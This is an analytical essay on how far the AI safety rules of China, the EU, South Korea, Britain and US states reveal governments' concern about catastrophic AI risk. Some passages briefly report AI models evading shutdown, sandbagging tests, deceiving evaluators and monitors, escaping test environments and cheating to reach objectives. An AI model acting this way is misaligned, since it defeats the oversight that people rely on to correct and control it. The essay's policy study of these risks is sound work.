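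The same document includes much that has nothing to do with catastrophe. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, notes entries on ideological security, "cognitive warfare", cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. TC260 classes supply disruption from other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI, alongside faulty chips and software. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to choose sides. In its opening principles, TC260 describes innovation and development as the first task. In the same sentence, it makes preventing risk the starting point and the goal of governance, and calls for the study of common norms for catastrophic risks.

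In Jervis's terms, the framework is much closer to a signal than to an index. The government gave up little by publishing it, and its drafters expected foreigners to read it, since the Chinese text comes with a full English version. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman cited the framework a day after its release, when journalists asked about American warnings on AI. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a concerned government would publish such a document with probability 0.9 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.6, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5. That would raise a foreign analyst's estimate of the probability that the government is concerned from 0.30 to about 0.39.

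The ratio should perhaps be higher, because TC260's guidance sometimes becomes a requirement in practice. After the 2023 Measures came out, the committee wrote the technical documents explaining how developers should comply. OhmyNews describes a similar route for the new framework, from national standards to rules for each industry and then to the way companies grade their own risks. TC260's passages on deception and shutdown have not mattered a great deal so far, but they could if they follow that route.

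### Rules in preparation

China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, which is the nearest candidate for such hardening. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety and governance research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. Zhao lists two related TC260 practice guides, which companies need not follow. One, from July 2026, covers deploying and using agents, and the other, on developing them, went out for public comment on 18 September.

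A mandatory standard would change companies' obligations more than it would change what foreigners can infer about the government's concern about catastrophic risk. Even a government without that concern has good reason to want obedient AI agents, because unreliable ones would hamper its plan to spread AI through the economy and hostile ones could attack its networks. A rule that stopped companies from training or releasing a model once it passed a danger threshold would be stronger evidence, because a government that did not fear catastrophe would gain far less from it.

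On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a senior NDRC official, announced broader plans at a briefing. He said the agency was speeding up legislation to supervise AI from development to use, covering everything from data to computing power. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, he also said developers and operators must strengthen risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* presents the plan as one of the most comprehensive attempts yet to prevent loss of control over AI.

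Wang also announced several concessions to industry. Companies will get transition periods, and regulators will set up sandboxes, where companies can experiment under supervision with more room for error. The NDRC will review the rules regularly and change those that no longer fit, and it will keep encouraging open AI development until at least 2030. Incident reports would be valuable to foreign governments if they became public, but Wang's reported remarks do not cover how serious an incident must be to require a report or what happens to a company that conceals one.

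Observers have reason to wait for the text of China's promised AI law. Singer and Sheehan recount that China planned a comprehensive AI law earlier in the decade but put it off when it feared falling behind after ChatGPT appeared. In May 2026 Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, again promised comprehensive legislation, this time for the "sound development" of AI. A separate draft from October would restrict exports of advanced AI, and the commerce ministry defended it partly as a way to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

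### Do the rules protect the Party or humanity?

Samm Sacks often hears Western commentators say that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Communist Party. She thinks they use this claim as an excuse to block new safeguards in the United States.

The binding rules support the commentators, and she concedes that Party control is central to these rules. In November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft rules on data for AI that continue the emphasis on content. etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) reported that the draft would bar AI companies from generating content that endangers national security or departs from mainstream values.

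The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which adds to the confusion. Singer and Sheehan write that before late 2022, "AI safety" in China largely meant controlling content. A foreign official who reads that Beijing has tightened its AI safety rules therefore has to check which kind of safety they cover.

However, some of the guidance is hard to explain as censorship. A model that disables its shutdown script or deliberately fails a test isn't spreading dissent, so a committee interested only in ideology would have little reason to describe such behavior in detail. Samm Sacks also points to a September 2026 report on frontier AI risks, linked to the CAC, that covers dangers ranging from attacks on energy and health systems to catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. She says the report could easily pass for an American or European safety memo.

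The distinction between protecting the Party and protecting humanity also matters less than it sounds. A party that intends to stay in power has reason to fear AI that nobody can control, since it would lose power along with everyone else. A rival deciding whether to be cautious needs to know whether Chinese leaders would regard a catastrophe as a great loss, even if for entirely selfish reasons.

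### Does China leave its industry unrestrained?

In the autumn of 2026 Trump and David Sacks held that China does not restrain its AI industry. If they were right, American safeguards would slow only the American industry.

Beijing has repeatedly restrained Chinese technology companies through regulation. In 2023 companies held back chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished the generative AI rules, and they released several major products soon after the rules took effect. Matt Sheehan has noted that testing requirements delayed some launches and drove some companies out of generative AI, according to Mint. In the summer of 2026 Samm Sacks heard from Chinese companies worried about the companion chatbot regulation, and some had removed their AI agents from app stores. Earlier in the decade Beijing stopped Ant Group's stock market listing, fined Alibaba $2.8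 billion and largely destroyed the for-profit tutoring business.

A narrower version of the claim is much stronger. None of these accounts describes a binding Chinese rule that makes a company stop training or withhold a model because the model might cause a catastrophe. The government is also pushing hard for wider use of AI. Its "AI Plus" initiative aims for more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030.

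The two countries were most visibly divided that autumn over independent evaluators. Amodei had proposed placing them inside AI companies, with continuing access while a model is in training. China has no such requirement, but neither did the United States, where, as Zhao observes, the idea was only a proposal.

Singer and Sheehan's explanation of Chinese restraint does not depend on fear of catastrophe. They divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods and find that Beijing loosens regulation when it feels technologically weak and tightens it when it feels strong. Beijing regulated lightly until early 2020, cracked down until late 2022, and eased off after the shock of ChatGPT. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 restored Beijing's confidence, but the economy stayed weak, so the next change in policy was hard to predict.

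By 2026 Chinese models had come close to the best American ones, so, given this pattern, even an unconcerned government might have been tightening its rules. That year, AI agents from American laboratories also broke into real companies' systems, and on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned about models that escape test environments and attack outside systems. Confidence and alarm would both have led to more rules, but the subjects TC260 chose, such as deception and escape, fit alarm better, since tightening out of confidence had previously meant more control over content and companies.

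### Concern that comes second to growth

Several specialists think Beijing's concern is real but ranks below economic growth. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judged that safety had risen among Beijing's priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. The fullest case study is of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Those institutes are government-backed and work on AI risks, in some cases by testing models.

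CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to explain how CnAISDA works. It is a network of existing organisations, centred on Tsinghua University, that also includes Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of AI. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions, and it also advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test frontier models itself, although some of its members run their own tests.

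In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025), Elmgren, Singer and Guest added that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget and no website in Chinese. An NDRC official had publicly confirmed that the government backed it, but its exact relationship to the state was unclear. The earlier study concluded that the government probably backed it mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

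That conclusion is persuasive, even though an institute that mostly talks to foreigners requires little commitment and a government with no fear of catastrophe could want one for prestige. The people CnAISDA put forward are not an obvious choice for such a government. They include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, who told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated". CnAISDA's founding document also calls for early warning thresholds for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. France and India had announced their own institutes a few weeks earlier without discussing the possibility that AI might be hard to control.

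Elmgren and colleagues wrote that CnAISDA, like China's wider AI safety community, had taken little substantive action on global-scale risks. Their judgement predates the agent policy, version 3.0 of the framework and the work on a mandatory standard, so it probably understates what Beijing is now preparing to do. Their ranking of priorities has remained more accurate, since TC260 put innovation first in the same document that describes models deceiving their evaluators, and the NDRC announced its new legislation together with concessions to industry.

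### Did the companies keep their promises?

Elmgren and colleagues treat Chinese companies' behaviour as a key test of Chinese concern. In December 2024 a Chinese industry alliance published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent (Singer and Sheehan count 16). These closely resembled the commitments that AI developers from around the world, some of them Chinese, had made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. Elmgren and colleagues report that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments by October 2025, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. They also report that DeepSeek was conspicuously missing from a second round of the Chinese commitments in July 2025.

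An unnamed reader called the article "highly misleading" in a comment beneath it. The reader said the second round was only the alliance's plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet and DeepSeek's absence meant nothing. The reader added that DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed how they were carrying out the original Chinese commitments in July 2025, seven months after signing them.

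Both sides could be right about whether the promises were kept, because the article's complaint is about the Seoul commitments and the reader's answer is about the Chinese ones. If the reader's account of the second round is correct, it removes the suspicion about DeepSeek. However, a company's description of its own compliance is weak evidence that it complied.

A foreign government can also learn less about Beijing from the dispute than it seems. The commitments were voluntary, so companies that broke them did not break the law. If Beijing cared strongly about such promises, it could have made them binding, as California and New York have done with safety plans for large frontier developers.

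### Overlap with Western priorities

Samm Sacks and Brian Tse see growing agreement between China and the West. Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. Sacks thinks some Chinese rules go further than Western ones. She cites the companion chatbot regulation and a September 2026 ruling by China's highest court that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property.

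Her examples of binding rules show that Beijing will burden its companies when it regards a harm as real, but they are weaker evidence that it fears catastrophe. A government can punish a chatbot maker for a teenager's suicide without believing that AI could kill millions. Still, an American who doubts that China would sacrifice anything for safety should take the examples seriously.

Chinese and Western thinking on catastrophic risk overlaps most clearly in how the risks are described. TC260 lists the same behaviours that worry American and British researchers, and Shanghai AI Lab has used testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute to look for some of them. Elmgren and colleagues note that China had previously engaged little with strategic deception by AI or the use of AI to make biological and chemical weapons.

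OhmyNews is more sceptical about what the common vocabulary means. It argues that Americans see the danger as technology escaping human control, while the Chinese government sees it as technology escaping the order of state and society. By the Chinese definition, American export controls are a danger, and TC260 did list them as one. OhmyNews's contrast is overstated, since TC260 also writes of keeping AI under human control. But TC260's list is so long, ranging from rogue agents to carbon limits, that an item's presence doesn't show how much the government fears it.

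The overlap may be more useful for negotiation than for judging what each government believes. Zhao thinks the most practical starting points for cooperation are incident notification, uncontrollable agents and misuse by non-state groups. Each government could want help with those problems even if it did not expect a catastrophe.

### Warnings written in Chinese

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues against dismissing all Chinese talk of catastrophic AI risk as a performance for foreigners. Most of the statements it examines appeared in Chinese on Chinese platforms, many of them in speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. This would have been a very ineffective way to deceive foreigners, and the statements mainly shaped opinion at home.

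This applies Jervis's argument about indices to speech. The argument is strongest for people who spoke early. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, wrote in 2015 about a "superbrain" that might surpass humans, long before safety was a diplomatic subject. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, told a conference in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary.

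But a speaker who isn't performing for foreigners may have other motives. Logogram suggests that some experts want to look like farsighted members of a global elite. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Party, so their lack of public disagreement with official policy is weak evidence of what they think.

Spending helps show whether people who call for AI safety mean it. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his lab supports one of China's largest and best groups of safety researchers. Huang has called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, yet his academy has not been a major producer of safety research. Both run state-backed institutions, so their budgets are closer to government action than their speeches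 are.

The same reasoning applies to less prominent writers closer to the Party. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, proposed that regulators prepare for an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl accident by setting safety thresholds and planning for worst cases. He wrote the article in Chinese at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, with funding from a state project on national security law. Because he was a doctoral student, the article doesn't show that Party leaders expect an AI disaster, but it does show that people at the school can discuss one openly.

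## Can places without leading AI developers send the signal?

When Beijing imposes safety rules on Alibaba or DeepSeek, it slows companies it wants to succeed. The European Union has gone further than China in writing binding law that covers catastrophic AI risk, but its strictest duties fall mostly on American companies. It is therefore unclear to a foreign observer what the EU gave up by imposing them.

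### Articles 51 to 55

The AI Act covers many civilian uses of AI, from recruitment software to medical devices. Articles 51 to 55 deal with general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Article 51 puts a model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The European Commission can also designate other models, and it can change the threshold as technology advances.

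*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the developers of these models four duties:

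- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level";
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks.

These duties come on top of the paperwork that Article 53 requires of general-purpose AI developers more broadly, such as technical documentation and a summary of the training data. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect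 AI models, block market access*.

The Act's definition of systemic risk is so broad that a legislature worried only about discrimination and disinformation could have written it. It includes large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) does mention weapons and problems of control, but recitals create no duties.

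### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is much more specific. This voluntary document, published in July 2025, shows developers how to comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote it, including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has warned of catastrophe for years. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four risks that developers must always assess.

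One is loss of control, which the chapter describes as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its possible causes include deception, self-replication and power-seeking. Another is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, where developers have to consider whether the model would make such weapons significantly easier to build or more destructive. The other two are large-scale cyberattacks and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

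For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, and it should release the model only when every risk is acceptable. It also gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework, including estimates of when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has built. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

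CSET (2025) judged that the chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing at the time. But it pointed out two weaknesses: developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and they have to publish summaries of their safety reports only in limited circumstances.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts of the list of four risks also included infringements of fundamental rights. Developers still have to consider these when they look for further risks, but the final compulsory list is closer to catastrophic risk than the Act's own definition is. The narrower list is better evidence of what worried the drafters than of what worried European governments. But the governments did endorse it, since the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, both confirmed the Code as an adequate way to comply.

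The law may also apply to models that a developer never releases, as Andrš (2026) explains in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. China's Interim Measures bind only services offered to the public. The difference matters because loss of control could begin on a developer's own computers. A regulator that cared only about protecting consumers would have little reason to regulate unreleased models.

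The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign and, according to TechInformed, said the Code set Europe "down the wrong path". No Chinese company signed. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

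### Regulating other countries' companies

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledged that only "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk. CSET's four examples of such models in 2025 were GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all American. The Business Times' *EU's AI Act has a global reach, but leaves European innovation behind* describes the EU as leading in AI regulation but lagging in AI development. If that is right, the EU gives up little by slowing frontier developers, so its rules are weak evidence of what it would sacrifice if it were ahead in AI development.

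In the earlier licensing example, the law cost developers 20, and a government that counted half of that as its own loss would enact it only if it was concerned. If domestic companies bear just a tenth of the burden, they lose 2, and the government's cost *c* falls from 10 to 1. An unconcerned government, which gains 5 from side benefits and from being believed abroad, would then enact the law too. Its side benefits might even be larger, because a rule that hampers leading foreign developers can help local companies catch up.

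However, the losses of European developers are only part of what the EU loses by regulating. Europeans also lose when companies withhold products from them, and the EU risks a quarrel with the government whose companies it regulates. In the example, these other losses would have to add more than 4 to *c* for the rule to show that the EU was concerned.

The best figures on late and missing AI products come from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. According to Euronews's (2026) report on the study, at least 11 percent of companies' model releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The share was at least 7 percent in Britain, and about 26 percent for Meta's releases in the EU. The web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model in the world, reached the EU 71 days late, although European software developers could build on the model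 from the first day.

Rules meant to prevent catastrophe caused little of this delay. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, but this was chiefly data protection law, which the EU would have even without the AI Act. Claude 3 Opus came out in early 2024, more than a year before the systemic-risk duties began. Britain has similar data protection law but no AI Act, so the four-point gap between Britain and the EU is a rough estimate of what all the EU's other rules add, including its AI safety rules. GovAI also found that delays generally became less common over time.

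Other examples are just as hard to attribute to safety rules. Euronews (2025) reported that Google brought AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results, to eight of the 27 EU member states nine months after the American launch. In September 2026 Apple withheld its new Siri from iPhones in the EU. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* says the exact reasons are unknown, and Apple withheld it from China too. The App Association, a trade group with an interest in lighter regulation, claims that delayed AI models and launches cost small technology companies in the EU and Britain an average of €94,000 to €322,000 a year each. That average includes British companies, so it is a poor measure of the AI Act's cost.

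Mistral is the European company most exposed to these duties, and there appears to be no public estimate of what they cost it. It has released many models openly, but Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the legal text, shows that open-source models with systemic risk are not exempt from the documentation duties. The fixed costs of testing and reporting are also a greater burden for a company of Mistral's size than for Google. However, Mistral voiced support for the Code before signing it, which would be odd if it expected the Code to severely damage its business.

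Regulating foreign companies has caused friction with Washington, which offsets part of the discount. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The EU endorsed the Code even though it depends on the United States for much of its defence and trade. Nobody has credibly estimated the resulting harm to the EU. The safety chapter was probably not the main source of friction, since xAI accepted it while calling the rest of the Code "overreach".

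These losses make the EU's rules more than talk, but most of the losses come from other laws or are too uncertain to count for much. It is therefore largely fair to discount the rules as evidence of what Europe would sacrifice.

### Evidence about the danger itself

A foreign official may care less about Europe's willingness to make sacrifices than about whether AI is dangerous. A government outside the AI race could be a more credible source on that question because it has no lead to protect. The US and Chinese governments both have reasons to feign concern or hide it.

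Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Washington and Beijing are preoccupied with who has the best models and pay too little attention to what the models do. It says Britain should fill the gap with technical expertise. Nguyen, in *Assuring Intelligence*, likewise argues that a country can shape AI governance without having the most advanced models if others trust it. He adds that European buyers give little weight to Chinese state certification. His subject is selling AI, but an American official would probably be even more sceptical of a Chinese certificate than a European buyer would.

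The weakness of this reply is that a bystander loses little by adopting a rule that proves unnecessary. In the earlier example, a rule halves the chance of a loss worth 1,000. If the rule has no other benefits, a government that faces a cost of 1 will enact it when it puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent or higher. A government that faces a cost of 10 will wait until its estimate reaches 2 percent. An observer who sees Europe adopt the rule at a cost of 1 therefore learns only that Europe's estimate is at least 0.2 percent. Europe would also suffer in a catastrophe but would get little of the profit from winning the AI race, so it has reason to be cautious about risks that a leader would accept.

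The absence of a rule is more revealing when the rule would impose little burden. A place without leading AI developers that won't accept even a small burden presumably sees very little danger, unless it thinks its rule would do nothing to reduce that danger. The EU has some grounds for thinking its rule would work beyond Europe, because, as CSET notes, training a frontier model is so expensive that companies are unlikely to build a separate one for each jurisdiction.

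Places with no AI race to win still have interests at stake. Chatham House advises Britain not to copy an American ban on Chinese open-weight models, partly because British start-ups need cheap AI. This doesn't make Chatham House's warnings about safety wrong.

When a place without leading AI developers passes an AI safety rule, the investigation behind the rule is better evidence about the danger than the rule itself. An official who doubts that models deceive their testers will learn more from a careful experiment than from the fact that 27 governments told companies to run one.

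### South Korea and Britain

South Korea has developers such as Naver and LG, so its rules could in principle involve more sacrifice than the EU's. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Operators of what the government calls high-performance AI may have to manage risks throughout a system's life and protect its users, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide, lists further criteria, including a potential broad impact on fundamental rights. That wording is much less directly about mass death or loss of control than the EU's Code is.

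At first these duties required nothing of Korean developers. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Fines cannot exceed 30 million won, about $20,300, and the government can impose them only on companies that ignore an order to correct a violation. Officials described the law as primarily a way to foster the industry and promised a grace period of at least a year. But *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the science ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties altogether. The refusal showed some willingness to disappoint companies, though keeping the duties is a small concession to safety when no company yet has to comply.

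Britain has almost no frontier developers of its own, since Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. It has relied mainly on testing models instead of legislating. British taxpayers fund this testing through the AI Security Institute, so it isn't weakened as evidence in the way that rules burdening foreign companies are. The spending is still only modest evidence of concern, because the sum is small for a national government and Britain gains prestige and expertise in return. The institute's findings are more valuable. Chatham House cites the institute's research from July 2026, in which every model tested sometimes cheated to achieve an objective.

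### What Washington and Beijing can learn

American officials can learn from the EU roughly what safety duties would cost their own industry. Most of the leading American developers signed the Code and have gone on competing. But if companies already run safety tests for Europe, an American law requiring the same tests would cost them little more, so Chinese officials should treat it as weaker evidence of American concern. They also shouldn't count what American companies do under European law as evidence of Washington's concern, especially since Washington objected to the Code.

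The EU's rules can reveal something about both American and Chinese companies. In August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures, the news site Arab48 reported that October. If the Commission publishes its findings, Washington and Beijing could each compare their own developers with the other's. But the companies' answers would describe their precautions, which may have little to do with what either government fears.

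South Korea will provide a better test when a Korean model approaches 10²⁶ operations. If the ministry then raises the threshold to exempt a national champion, observers can conclude that it was never willing to sacrifice much for safety. If it keeps the threshold and makes the company comply, it will have enforced its rules on a leading domestic developer, which the EU has had little opportunity to do.

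British test results require the least trust in anyone's motives, because an American or Chinese laboratory can repeat the tests on its own models. A Chinese official who sees the same cheating in a Chinese model has reason to worry even without trusting the British government, but still won't know whether anyone in the White House is worried.

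## What does the United States signal when its states regulate and Washington resists?

California, New York and Illinois have written catastrophic AI risk into binding law, which Beijing has not done. Each state requires frontier developers to plan for that risk and report on it. But Congress has passed no comparable law, and the White House has spent a year trying to override the states. A foreign official has to work out whose concern the state laws reflect and what the federal resistance to them means.

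### What the state laws require

The three laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

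Fifty casualties is far below what most people mean by an AI catastrophe. Even so, a legislature that cared only about consumer protection would have had little reason to mention models that evade control. The definition also has gaps, since all three laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

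A frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold South Korea uses. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.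 Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

| Law | Start | Deadline for reporting incidents | Main addition to California's model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | 15 days | – | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | 72 hours | Disclosure of ownership, renewed every two years | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
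| SB 315 (Illinois) | Disclosure of ownership from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's law resembles California's SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on it. She signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature had agreed to amend the act, and the March 2026 amendments brought it into line with SB 53. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, creates an office that can add reporting requirements.

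Illinois went further with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which lets auditors see unredacted documents and bars them from having a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Akerman, a law firm, points out that California and New York had no clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. It compares the Illinois approach to securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to judge it.

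California added two laws on auditing in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Both laws therefore mainly cover auditors. A California State Assembly analysis calls the verification organisations "super-auditors" that can judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. CIO Dive's summary doesn't mention any requirement for developers to hire one, a new definition of catastrophic risk or a maximum fine. According to the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier version of AB 1405 set standards for audits that other state laws require, so its effect would depend on those laws.

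None of the three frontier laws lets a state block a model because it is dangerous. They come closest by requiring a developer to follow its own framework. If a developer promised to withhold any model above a certain level of risk, releasing one would break the law, but the developer decides what to promise.

### Washington's attempts to displace them

Under preemption, federal law overrides state law. Its supporters first tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill. President Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes his executive order of 11 December 2025, which directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with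 "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

In February 2026 the White House opposed a Republican AI bill in Utah. State representative Doug Fiefia had proposed a law much like SB 53, requiring safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protections. A state House committee passed it without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the administration then wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate.

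In 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over a different kind of law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring. Colorado replaced the Act in May, before any court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal law already overrides such an act wherever the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast reports no suit against the California, New York or Illinois laws.

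The main proposals in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze.

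In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. But it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the three state laws.

The November 2026 midterm elections changed the outlook. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress and that Trahan was reworking the bill. On 19 November she published an outline for "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

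The argument continued at a panel in Washington on 1 December, where Fiefia said he would reintroduce his Utah bill, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He opposed broad preemption but thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

### What a state law reveals about the president

States don't make foreign policy, so their laws are very weak evidence of what the president believes. California would probably have passed SB 53 whether or not the president feared a catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio for SB 53 as evidence of that fear is close to 1.

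The likelihood ratio could even be below 1, making a state law evidence that the president is unconcerned, because states sometimes act when Washington does not. Jerry McNerney, the California senator who wrote SB 813, said that his state was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Suppose a state would pass such a law with probability 0.8 under an unconcerned president, but only 0.6 under a concerned one, who might supply a federal rule instead. An observer who put the chance that the president was concerned at 0.30 should then lower it to about 0.24 when the state passes the law.

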